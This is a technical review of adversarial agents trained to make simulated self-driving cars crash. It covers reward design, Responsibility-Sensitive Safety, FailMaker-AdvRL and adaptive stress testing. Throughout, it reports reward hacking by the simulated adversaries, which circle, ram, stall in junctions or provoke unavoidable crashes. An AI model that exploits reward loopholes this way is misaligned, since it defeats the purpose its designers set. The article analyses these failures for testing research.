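# Implausible behaviour by adversarial agents in driving-scenario generation, and the constraints used to prevent it

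## How simulated adversaries are trained, and what makes their behaviour implausible

Developers of self-driving cars test the driving software in simulation as well as on the road. In one common kind of test, they train a simulated road user (the *adversary*), usually another car or a pedestrian, to make the car running the software (the *tested car*) crash. Research papers also call the tested car the ego vehicle, the AV or the system under test. Each crash is supposed to reveal a weakness in the software, but many do not, because the adversary moved as no real road user would or left the tested car no way to avoid the crash.

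### Why engineers look for crashes in simulation

Fatal crashes are too rare to find in useful numbers by test driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate in the United States at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They expect society to demand that machines do a thousand times better, which means one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours of testing is 30 billion miles, and the developer would have to start again after changing even one line of planning code. Even a test that long could miss the accidents it was meant to find. If an accident has a very small probability p per hour, a tester who drives for 1/p hours still has about a 37% chance of seeing none.

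Milder accidents are more frequent but still scarce, and nobody can safely stage them on a public road. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a Waymo average of 210,000 km between them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the need for simulation has grown more pressing since automated cars went into service on public roads.

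Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were also sceptical of simulation, because a simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy very well but fail on the next if the new policy does something odd that confuses human drivers and that nobody modelled. This is a strong objection to statistical claims such as "the car crashes once in N hours". A test with an adversary supports the much weaker claim that the software fails in at least one situation. This claim is useful only if the situation could arise on a road and a better driver would have handled it safely.

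Ordinary simulated traffic seldom produces dangerous situations. Ransiek, Reis and Sax (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Agents for Realistic Driving Simulation*, describe the two usual kinds. Replayed vehicles follow a recording and do not react when the tested car behaves differently from the recorded one. Rule-based vehicles do react, but they tend to yield too readily and often stop to avoid a collision. Researchers have therefore turned to adversaries, which *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to generating dangerous scenarios.

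### The adversary's learning problem

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each time step t, the state s_t contains the positions, headings and speeds of the road users and perhaps a map. The adversary takes an action a_t, such as accelerating and steering by some amount, and a transition function produces the next state. The tested car's software stays fixed throughout and is part of the transition function, so the tested car is part of the adversary's environment, like the friction of the road.

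The adversary's policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. A reward function R gives a number for each step. The sum of those numbers over one run is the *return*, and training looks for a policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is one run of the simulation, from its first step to step T. Li and colleagues instead minimise the tested car's own reward. In practice, designers mostly write an *adversarial reward* directly, which scores crashes, near misses or closeness to the tested car. The simplest version gives 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else.

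The designer decides what counts as an action. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk. At every step, the adversary chose six numbers for each pedestrian, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

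*Reinforcement learning* trains the adversary by trial and error. The adversary acts, the simulator returns a reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that preceded high rewards. REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, computes how the policy's parameters affect the log-probability of each action taken, multiplies that by the reward, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Reinforcement learning can treat the tested car as a black box, though it may need many runs. It also needs no recordings of crashes. Ransiek and colleagues say it predominates for this reason, because dangerous behaviour is so rare in recorded traffic that an adversary would have little to imitate.

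*Trajectory optimisation* starts from one scene and treats the adversary's sequence of actions, or its path, as a list of numbers to adjust. Li and colleagues describe a version that computes vehicle motion with a bicycle model, which reduces a car to one steered front wheel and one rear wheel. This prevents some implausible motion, such as sliding sideways into the tested car. The model is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how slightly more steering now would change the gap between the two cars three seconds later, then adjust the whole sequence to move the adversary towards a collision. They cite Hanselmann and colleagues for a cost function with three parts: the distance between the adversary and the tested car, a term that keeps several adversaries from hitting each other, and a term that keeps them on the drivable area. Trajectory optimisation produces a single scene, whereas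 reinforcement learning produces a policy that can respond to whatever the tested car does.

### Reward hacking

Either method will find whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour the designer never considered. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For example, if the purpose was to find bad driving by the tested car, an adversary that rams a stationary car is reward hacking.

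In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to the term "reward hacking" because it unfairly blames the agent "for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". They speak of learnable loopholes instead. In their example, an agent drives in circles because each lap collects the reward for progress again. A better learning algorithm would only make it circle more efficiently. The objection seems right, and it is useful in practice because it directs engineers to the reward rather than the training procedure. "Reward hacking" remains the common name, and using it does no harm as long as readers remember that the error is the designer's.

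Knox and colleagues also offer a test, which compares the return of a run that shows the undesirable behaviour with the return of the same run changed just enough to remove it. If the run with the behaviour has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole.

Such flaws are common even when the goal is ordinary good driving. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and could estimate returns for nine of them. Seven of the nine scored a drive that ends in a crash halfway higher than staying parked. Designing adversaries is arguably harder, because designers want some crashes and not others, so they cannot simply penalise them all.

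### Four faults that go by the same names

Researchers call an adversary "unrealistic" or "implausible" for at least four reasons. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The first kind of implausible behaviour is *impossible motion*, which is movement that a real vehicle or pedestrian could not physically make. For example, a simulated pedestrian might step onto a crossing with the signal in their favour and accelerate at 6 m/s², about twice the estimate of 3.09 m/s² that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote for the sprinter Usain Bolt. Only the acceleration is wrong in this scene, since the pedestrian has the right of way and the tested car, 60 m away and travelling at town speed, has ample room to stop.

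*Unnatural driving* is physically possible, but human drivers hardly ever produce it. An example is a car on a clear road that gently varies its speed between 40 and 50 km/h every few seconds for several minutes. This breaks no ordinary traffic rule and doesn't endanger a car following at a sensible distance. If the tested car's software fails behind such a driver, the failure may be real, but the car's owners will rarely encounter it.

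An adversary that breaks traffic rules can still be plausible, because people often break them. Crossing a junction one second after the light turns red is familiar and physically easy, and a tested car that is still 60 m away can brake. A developer may well want such drivers in a test, since real cars have to cope with them. *Rule-breaking or blameworthy driving* becomes a fault in the adversary when its offence, rather than the tested car's driving, explains the crash.

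An *unavoidable collision* is one that no driving policy of the tested car could have prevented from the state it was put in. It can happen even when the adversary drives perfectly. For example, suppose a simulation starts with the tested car travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m behind a car that is waiting at a red light, with traffic on both sides. The waiting car stays stationary, and the tested car hits it whatever its software does.

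Existing measures separate some of these faults. In the survey by Ransiek and colleagues, kinematic metrics check steering and acceleration against fixed ranges, which catches impossible motion. Imitation metrics compare simulated with recorded driving, for instance through histograms of speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and can help identify unnatural driving. Map metrics count off-road driving, wrong-way driving, and signal and speed-limit violations. Interaction metrics include the collision rate, which the survey defines as the fraction of agents in a scenario that collide with another agent. In tests with an adversary, *collision rate* can also mean the share of runs that end with the tested car in a collision. Neither figure shows which crashes a good driver could have avoided.

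Researchers use "feasibility" in two senses. Ransiek and colleagues apply it to the adversary's own actions, meaning that a vehicle could physically steer and accelerate that way. In *SaFeR* (2026), which treats physical feasibility, adversarial strength and behavioural realism as competing aims, a feasible scenario is one that the tested car can still solve. A generator could satisfy either requirement and violate the other. Work on unavoidable collisions uses the second sense, asking whether the tested car, in a given state, still has some way to avoid a collision. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists several ways to check that a scene is fair to the tested car: searching for a trajectory that would have escaped, imposing limits based on reachable states or safety margins, and comparing the tested car with a reference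 driver to decide who was at fault.

### Two crashes with the same score

A stopping-distance calculation shows how rewarding an adversary for crashes leads to implausible behaviour. In this example, the car has no room to swerve. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is about 16 m at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 7 m/s².

A car travelling at 15 m/s cannot avoid a stationary obstacle that appears 10 m ahead by braking. Even if it brakes at full strength immediately, it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the obstacle appears 25 m ahead, the car has 9 m to spare, so it can stop in time if its software reacts within about 0.6 seconds. If the software takes a full second, the car has only 10 m left when it starts braking and again hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

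A reward based only on whether a crash occurs gives both collisions the same score, though the first is unavoidable and only the second reveals a weakness. Rewarding harder impacts would not help, because the impact speeds are equal. A bonus for early crashes would favour the unavoidable crash, which comes after 0.8 seconds rather than 1.8. That crash is also easier for the adversary to cause, since the same attack works against any software. Training is therefore likely to settle on the unavoidable crash, even though engineers learn nothing from it.

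*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. It used language models to write attack scenarios for two cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared them with scenarios from two earlier generators: PAFOT, which uses a genetic algorithm, and ChatScene, which works from text descriptions. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the tested car. A collision counted as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before it, the tested car had 5 m of room at its side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, calculated as v²/(2a) + 1.5 m for speed v and braking deceleration a = 6.5 m/s².

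| Target speed of the tested car | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 40% avoidable | 31% avoidable | 24% avoidable |
| 48 mph | 80% avoidable | 31% avoidable | 79% avoidable |

At the higher speed, most of the crashes each generator found were unavoidable by this measure. This was also true of Teach-to-Crash, although its language model was instructed to prefer avoidable crashes. PAFOT's search favours scenarios with short times to collision. In a few runs it produced bursts of almost immediate crashes, and Ghazal and colleagues suspect it had learned to place a car right beside the tested car.

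Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds behind these percentages themselves and call the result weak evidence. The two-second window also makes the measure depend on speed. A car that holds 60 mph covers about 54 m in two seconds but needs 57 m to stop under the formula. If it hits a stationary obstacle at that speed with no room at the side, the crash can never count as avoidable, however long the obstacle was in view. At 48 mph the car covers 43 m and needs only 37 m to stop. Some of the jump between the two rows may therefore come from the measure itself, although PAFOT's figure did not change.

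Every crash is unavoidable in its last instant, so whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on when we judge it. Some researchers instead check whether each state lies in the *largest feasible region*, the set of all states from which at least one driving policy keeps the tested car safe.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach classifies crashes by who was to blame. Designers of adversaries do this with *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and correct reactions that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, then at Mobileye, published in 2017 as a standard for self-driving cars.

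Its best-known formula concerns two cars that drive in the same direction, one behind the other. The rear car has speed v_r and the front car v_f. The smallest safe gap between them is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max,\mathrm{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\mathrm{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\mathrm{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\mathrm{brake}}}\right]_+$$

The formula describes a worst case. The front car brakes at a_max,brake, the hardest braking that can reasonably be expected. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a_max,accel during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it brakes. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake, and the third term is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance, because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. The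 plus sign on the bracket means that a negative result is set to zero.

In the earlier example, the rear car approaches a stationary obstacle (v_f = 0) at 15 m/s, takes 0.6 seconds to respond without accelerating, and then brakes at 7 m/s². It travels 9 m while responding and 16 m while braking, so the safe gap is 25 m. If the obstacle is instead a car that also travels at 15 m/s and brakes no harder than 7 m/s², that car moves at least 16 m before stopping, so a gap of 9 m is enough. If the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds, the required gap rises from 9 m to 12 m.

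Assigning blame requires a rule for how to respond as well as a safe distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, presents each rule as a pair: a condition checkable at any instant, and a *proper response*, a way of driving that prevents a collision if the driver starts it while the condition holds. For two cars in the same lane, the proper response begins when the gap falls below d_min. The rear car may accelerate by no more than a_max,accel during the response time and must then brake by at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake. A road user who departs from the proper response before a crash is responsible for that crash.

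Similar rules cover sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the direction that became unsafe last determines the response. When a car swerves in just ahead of another, the sideways gap became unsafe last, so the swerving car must stop its sideways movement. The other driver must still take evasive action if that is possible without causing another accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everybody follows the rules. For a single lane, they show that whenever a safe gap becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores it or stops the rear car before contact.

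The verdicts depend on the parameters. If a_max,brake is set very high, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and it is at fault at almost any normal following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. Under the model, a collision is not always the fault of one of the cars involved. For example, if a car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle that it had hidden from the driver behind, that driver may hit the stopped vehicle without having broken any rule.

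Whether a tested car could have avoided a collision also doesn't settle whether it is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian at a red signal who steps into the road when the approaching car is already too close to stop. The car is allowed to drive at normal speed and is not responsible, although a more timid driver who had slowed down beforehand would have missed the pedestrian. If a tested car follows another too closely, even an instant reaction may not prevent a collision when the car in front brakes, but the tested car is still to blame because it left too small a gap. Corso and colleagues show a simulated run in which a pedestrian walks into the front corner of a car that has braked hard to miss them. Under the RSS rules, the car drove properly at every step up to the collision.

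## Early adversaries paid for crashes, and paying them to drive well too

Judged by rules of blame like these, some of the first adversaries that researchers trained would have been at fault for the crashes they caused. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a car to hit another car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. At each step its reward was

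$$R_t = 200\,\eta_t - d_t$$

where η_t is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and d_t is the distance between the two cars. Nothing in the formula concerns how the adversary drives. Behzadan and Munir used it to compare two tested cars, one driven by a neural network and the other by a conventional planner. The adversary needed 51 seconds on average to hit the first and 22 seconds to hit the second, so they judged the first more resilient.

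*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) reports that in the published examples, this adversary came up behind the tested car at high speed. The tested car can hardly avoid such a crash, and on a real road the driver behind would be to blame. The comparison of times is also less informative, because a fast tested car takes longer to catch however well it avoids collisions.

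The adversary's returns suggest that it earned most of its reward by staying in contact with the tested car after the first hit. Its returns averaged 13,900 against one tested car and 15,400 against the other, but a single step can earn at most 200. If the published formula is complete, the adversary was in contact with the tested car for at least 70 steps per run.

### Circling, ramming and leaving the road

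*Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (Gupta, Coleman and Siegel, 2020) used a more elaborate reward. The adversary started some distance ahead of the tested car in CARLA, facing it. It earned reward for speed, for being close to the tested car and for hitting it, and lost reward for hitting anything else. Three further terms rewarded progress along a planned route, penalised straying far from it and penalised sharp steering. Without those three terms, the adversary circled in the roadway at top speed and blocked the tested car's path.

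Gupta and colleagues expected the circling to produce many hits but rejected it because the resulting data would lack variety. Their extra reward terms did not make the adversary a good driver. It was still rewarded more for driving faster towards the tested car, and they deliberately left traffic law out of the simulation. With all the terms in place, the adversary hit the original tested car in 22 of 100 trials. It hit two versions of the car that had trained with it 34 and 28 times, which Gupta and colleagues attributed to its practice against them.

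Those two versions nevertheless drove better than the original in ordinary traffic. Among 50 cars on autopilot, the original completed 95% of the route in 23% of trials, and the version trained longest did so in 61%. An implausible adversary can therefore be useful for training, even if its crashes are poor evidence about the tested car.

The same goes for the adversary trained at a junction in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021). It steered off the road most of the time while crossing. Sharif and Marijan counted this as a success because the unusual view confused the tested cars' camera-based software.

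Wachi (2019) observed in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that when several adversaries are rewarded only for crashes, they all try to collide with the tested car, which will then fail however good its software is.

### Wachi's personal reward

Wachi's remedy, FailMaker-AdvRL, gives each adversary an aim of its own, such as reaching a destination quickly and safely. Adversary i receives at step t

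$$r_i^t=\hat r_i^t+\alpha\,\bar r_i^t$$

where r̂ is the *personal reward* for its own driving, r̄ is the adversarial reward for the tested car's failure, and α sets the weight of the second against the first. An adversary that rams the tested car loses personal reward. Wachi treats a large loss of this kind as the sign of unnatural behaviour.

The simulator reports only at the end of a run whether the tested car failed, so Wachi has to decide which adversaries earned the crash reward, and for which actions.

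*Contributor identification* determines which adversaries get the reward. After a failure, the program re-runs the simulation with the tested car and one adversary at a time. Any adversary that makes the tested car fail in one of these re-runs is a class 1 contributor. The program then tries pairs of the remaining adversaries to find class 2 contributors, and continues up to a chosen group size. Ten adversaries need 10 re-runs for singles, up to 45 for pairs and up to 120 for groups of three, but Wachi argues that small groups are enough because most accidents involve few cars.

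*Adversarial reward allocation* then spreads the reward over the run. Each adversary gets a contribution score at each step,

$$g_i^t=\exp(-\beta\,\lVert s_0^t-s_i^t\rVert)$$

where s_0 and s_i are the positions of the tested car and the adversary, and β is a positive constant. The biggest contributor is the one in the lowest occupied class that came closest to the tested car. It receives a total of 1, divided among its steps in proportion to g. If it was 2, 1 and 0.5 units away over three steps and β is 2, those steps receive 3.5%, 26% and 70.5% of the reward. The other contributors are paid on the same scale, with a discount for higher classes.

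The distance between the cars is only a crude indicator of which action caused a failure. A swerve may force the tested car off course well before the two cars are closest, in which case later steps receive most of the reward. Wachi mentions time to collision and headway (the gap in seconds to the car in front) as alternatives.

The last component deals with the rarity of failures. The learning algorithm trains on samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. If the tested car seldom fails, almost all of these steps come from uneventful runs. Wachi keeps two buffers, one for runs where the tested car succeeded and one for runs where it failed. In the first of two experiments, the failure buffer supplied half of each training batch for the first 2,500 episodes and three quarters after that.

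### What the two experiments found

The first experiment used simple moving particles. The tested particle took the shortest path to a goal and moved away from any adversary that came near, while each adversary had its own goal to reach. The second used cars in Microsoft's AirSim simulator, on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. The tested car followed a path recorded from a human demonstration and kept its distance from nearby cars. An adversary's personal reward depended on its speed and on how closely it followed the same path. The adversary tried to make the tested car have an accident or arrive very late.

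Wachi ran 1,000 test episodes for each method. With one adversary, the failure rates of the tested agent and the adversary were as follows.

| Training method | Particles: tested / adversary | Cars: tested / adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 2.4% / 1.3% | 3.4% / 2.9% |
| Crash reward only | 98.9% / 98.0% | 98.0% / 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 8.6% / 1.2% | 5.4% / 1.9% |
| Both, split buffer | 11.4% / 0.9% | 8.1% / 2.6% |
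| Both, allocation | 60.8% / 1.2% | 42.3% / 1.8% |
| Both, allocation and identification | 79.6% / 1.0% | 65.6% / 2.0% |
| Full FailMaker-AdvRL | 95.6% / 1.0% | 78.1% / 2.8% |

With two adversarial cars, the full method made the tested car fail in 84.5% of episodes, while each adversary failed in just over 3%.

The personal reward stopped the ramming, but alone it left the adversary nearly harmless. Most of the gain came from allocation, which showed the adversary which steps had led to a failure. The tested car's failure rate also rose from 42.3% to 65.6% with contributor identification. This gain is harder to explain, because a single adversary leaves no contributors to tell apart and a faithful re-run would only repeat the original run. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of it, in which case the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

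Wachi measures naturalness by the adversary's failure rate, which catches ramming but not much else. In Wachi's example, the adversary touches nothing but causes the tested car to hit a rock. The crash could be due to a real weakness in the tested car, or the adversary could have cut in so sharply that no driver would have stayed on the road. A personal reward for speed and lane position doesn't distinguish the two cases.

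### Everything rests on the weight

A personal reward deters ramming only if the adversary loses more by ramming than it gains from the crash. Suppose an adversary can drive in three ways. Normal driving earns 10 points of personal reward per run, and the tested car crashes in 2% of runs anyway. Pressing the tested car, for instance by slowing in front of it, earns 9 points and leads to a crash in 40% of runs. Ramming earns 2 points and leads to a crash in 98%. If a crash is worth α points, the expected returns are:

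| Behaviour | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Pressing | 9.4 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Ramming | 3.0 | 11.8 | 21.6 |

At α = 1 the adversary does best by leaving the tested car alone, and at α = 20 by ramming it. Pressing the car, the only behaviour a tester wants, is its best strategy when α is between about 2.6 and 12.

If the developer improves the tested car so that pressing works in only 5% of runs, pressing earns 9.5 at α = 10, while ramming earns the most, 11.8. Changing α doesn't help, because the adversary drives normally below about 8.3 and rams above that. The weight that suited the weaker car therefore produces useless crashes against the better one, even though a developer needs the search most when the remaining faults are rare.

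Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, varied such a weight in CARLA. Three adversaries, which could only speed up or slow down, surrounded a tested car that was trying to change lanes. Their shared reward was

$$r_{adv}=-r_{ego}+\beta\,r_{rule}$$

The tested car's reward, r_ego, is −50 for a collision, 100 for a completed lane change and otherwise a tenth of the car's speed at each step. r_rule is −50 when an adversary breaks a traffic rule. This β is unrelated to Wachi's, and a small β has the same effect as a large α.

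The adversaries receive a reward of 50 for a crash and a penalty of 50β for a single rule violation. Illegally ramming the tested car therefore yields a net reward of 45 at β = 0.1, 0 at β = 1 and −50 at β = 2. Consistent with this, crash rates in simulation fell as β rose. At β = 0.1, the car behind in the target lane suddenly accelerated into the tested car, even though it would have been at fault.

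Chen and colleagues chose β = 1 because it gave varied behaviour that was neither too aggressive nor too timid. Even at this setting, the adversaries score better by ramming the driver than by allowing the lane change, which carries a 100-point penalty. Against a rule-based driver, they mostly chose the gentler option of blocking. That driver avoided crashing in most runs but completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, compared with over 99% in ordinary traffic. A driver trained by reinforcement learning, which had done equally well in ordinary traffic, crashed in 90.6% of runs against the adversaries.

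### Taking the worst actions away

Kuutti and colleagues relied on restrictions instead of a second reward. Their adversary could only be the car in front on a straight highway, so it could neither ram the tested car from behind nor cut in. Its acceleration had to stay between −6 and 2 m/s², and its speed within one of four ranges, such as 12 to 30 m/s. A penalty on unlikely or strenuous actions would only have discouraged them. Within these limits, the adversary's reward was 1 divided by the tested car's headway in seconds, capped at 100.

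Two neural networks drove the tested cars, with a target headway of 2 seconds. One had learned by imitating an expert driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Across 100,000 five-minute episodes in total, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network (about 22% of its episodes) and 16 with the reinforcement-learning network (about 0.03%).

The imitation network had looked safer in earlier tests. Neither network crashed in ten hours of driving behind a lead car with manually defined manoeuvres, including emergency ones, but the imitation network's headway never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.1.

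The adversary exposed a fault in the imitation network, which accelerated whenever its headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. In one training run, the adversary learned to speed up and slow down repeatedly until the tested car was close and accelerating hard, then brake as hard as it could. In another, it first slowed both cars, then accelerated away, waited for the tested car to chase it and braked.

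A better driver could have avoided these crashes. *ARC* (2021), a later paper by the same three researchers, explains that the limits exist to keep every collision preventable, and a rough calculation supports this claim. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with a 60 m gap, and the adversary brakes at 6 m/s² to its minimum of 12 m/s. On the most slippery road in the simulation, the tested car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². Even if it takes a full second to react, the gap shrinks by a little over 30 m before the speeds match.

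Confining the adversary to one lane ahead of the tested car narrows the search to faults in how that car follows another vehicle. The adversary's driving may also be unnatural, since few people alternate between hard acceleration and hard braking on an open highway.

### Two reward designs from 2025

Later designers kept adjusting the crash reward itself. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) made it depend on who crashes. On a simulated four-lane highway, the adversary earned 1 if only the tested car collided, 0.5 if both did, −1 if only the adversary did, and 0 otherwise.

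This ranks a provoked crash above a ramming, and a ramming above no crash. An adversary that can ram the tested car every time earns 0.5 per run. To do better without touching it, the adversary must make the tested car crash alone in more than half of all runs, which is unlikely if the tested car drives well. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a personal reward for keeping to its own path, but they define the adversary's total reward as the collision term alone, so nothing offsets the 0.5. They report success as a fall in the tested car's average reward, which does not distinguish rammings from provoked crashes.

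Rewarding every crash can also make the search less productive. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) found that an adversary rewarded equally for all crashes found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that could not react to the tested car. Their own reward depends on whether the adversary kept a safe distance, which makes it similar to a rule for assigning blame.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, turned the weight into a dial. Their method, ExamPPO, sets the intensity as an angle φ between 0 and π/2:

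$$r=\sin\varphi\; r_{adv}+\cos\varphi\; r_{eff}+\omega_p\, r_{penalty}+\omega_c\, r_{collision}$$

The term r_adv rewards the adversary for staying near the tested car, slowing it down, braking hard close to it and occupying the space ahead of it. The term r_eff rewards progress and penalises stalling. The penalty term covers leaving the road. The collision term is −1 up to φ = 3π/20 and +1 above that, so a small increase in φ can turn the penalty for a crash into a reward.

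Guo and colleagues tested five levels, from 10% to 90% of the maximum angle. The sign changes between the second and the third. At an intersection without signals, the share of runs that ended in a collision was:

| Tested driver | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
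| Reinforcement learning with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

For the first two drivers, collisions became common only once the adversary earned reward for them. The collision term is either on or off, although Guo and colleagues describe the control as smooth and continuous. Crash rates also depended on the road layout. The rule-based driver crashed in 80% of highway runs at level 5 but in only 16% of runs where two lanes merged.

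At level 3 the adversary pulled ahead of the tested car and braked sharply in its path. At level 4 it drove slowly in the tested car's lane until they collided, and at level 5 it almost stopped there. The reward favours this behaviour. If every weight inside r_adv were 1, an adversary that stalled in front of a stationary tested car would gain 1.8 per step for blocking it and holding it still, and lose 0.5 for stalling. After the sine and cosine are applied, the result is a net loss of about 0.2 at level 1 and a net gain of about 1.7 at level 5, before any bonus for a crash. In the PAIN experiments the adversary blocked the road when its reward omitted the terms for its own driving, and ExamPPO almost removes the equivalent term at high intensity.

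Few drivers would stop in a junction and wait to be hit, so this is unnatural driving. The crashes may still reveal real faults. In one of the intersection experiments, the tested car averaged 4.6 m/s. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops from that speed in about 1.5 m, so a competent driver would have stopped in time if the adversary had been stationary and in view for even a second.

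## Adaptive stress testing: penalties on unlikely or strenuous actions

The rewards described so far depend mainly on where an adversary drives and what it hits. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) also penalises the adversary for each unlikely action, which steers it towards plausible crashes. Engineers first used the method to test collision-avoidance software for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars in the crosswalk scenario described earlier, where the adversary controls the pedestrians and the car's sensor errors.

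### The search for the likeliest failure

AST searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, write this as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}\;P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

where E is the set of states that count as failures, such as collisions. They want the likeliest failure because no other failure can be more probable, so it gives an upper bound, and because it may point to a fault that engineers can repair.

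The probability of a run is a product over its steps, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a sum. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the adversary's reward at each step can be the log-probability of its action, or some stand-in for it. Corso and colleagues used a reward with three parts:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run reaches a failure}\\ -\alpha-\beta d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ -M(a) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

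The term d is the distance between the car and the pedestrian. It helps early in training, before the adversary has found a collision, by indicating whether it is getting closer. Corso and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000.

### From unlikely actions to strenuous ones

M(a) is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an action lies from the expected one, relative to how much actions usually vary:

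$$M(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here a is the list of numbers that the adversary chose, μ is the expected action, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how they vary together. Koren and colleagues set μ to zero. In other words, they expected pedestrians to hold their course at constant speed and sensors to make no errors. They also treated the numbers as independent, so Σ contains only a variance σ_j² for each number, and the formula becomes

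$$M(a)=\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

The penalty on unlikely actions measures the size of the action, giving more weight to components that rarely depart from zero. It therefore acts as an effort penalty, which increases as the adversary accelerates harder or adds larger sensor errors.

Koren and colleagues set the variance at 0.01 for a pedestrian's lateral acceleration and at 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and for each sensor error. A lateral acceleration of 0.3 m/s² and a longitudinal acceleration of about 0.95 m/s² then each give a distance of 3. They chose these variances so that pedestrians would mostly walk across the road, and they left a more realistic model of pedestrians to future work.

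The distance is only a stand-in for the log-probability. For a normal distribution, the log-probability of an action is −½M² plus a constant, so the exact penalty would be half the squared distance. Corso and colleagues used M itself, and Koren and colleagues used log(1 + M). The choice affects which crashes look likeliest. Compare a pedestrian who makes one violent movement at distance 15 with one who makes fifteen mild movements at distance 1:

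| Penalty per step | One step at distance 15 | Fifteen steps at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ½M² (exact, up to a constant) | 112.5 | 7.5 |
| M | 15 | 15 |
| log(1 + M) | 2.8 | 10.4 |

The violent movement is far less likely than the other under the exact penalty. The plain distance penalizes the two equally, and the logarithmic version penalizes the violent one less.

### Why the penalty hardly ever prevents a crash

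*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) runs a similar crosswalk scenario for at most 50 steps. An adversary that acts at distance 3 on all 50 steps receives a total penalty of 150. With the constants of Corso and colleagues, the penalty for ending without a collision is at least 10,000, and it is 12,000 if the pedestrian finishes 2 m from the car. Causing a collision would therefore score worse than avoiding one only if the adversary's actions had an average distance of more than 200.

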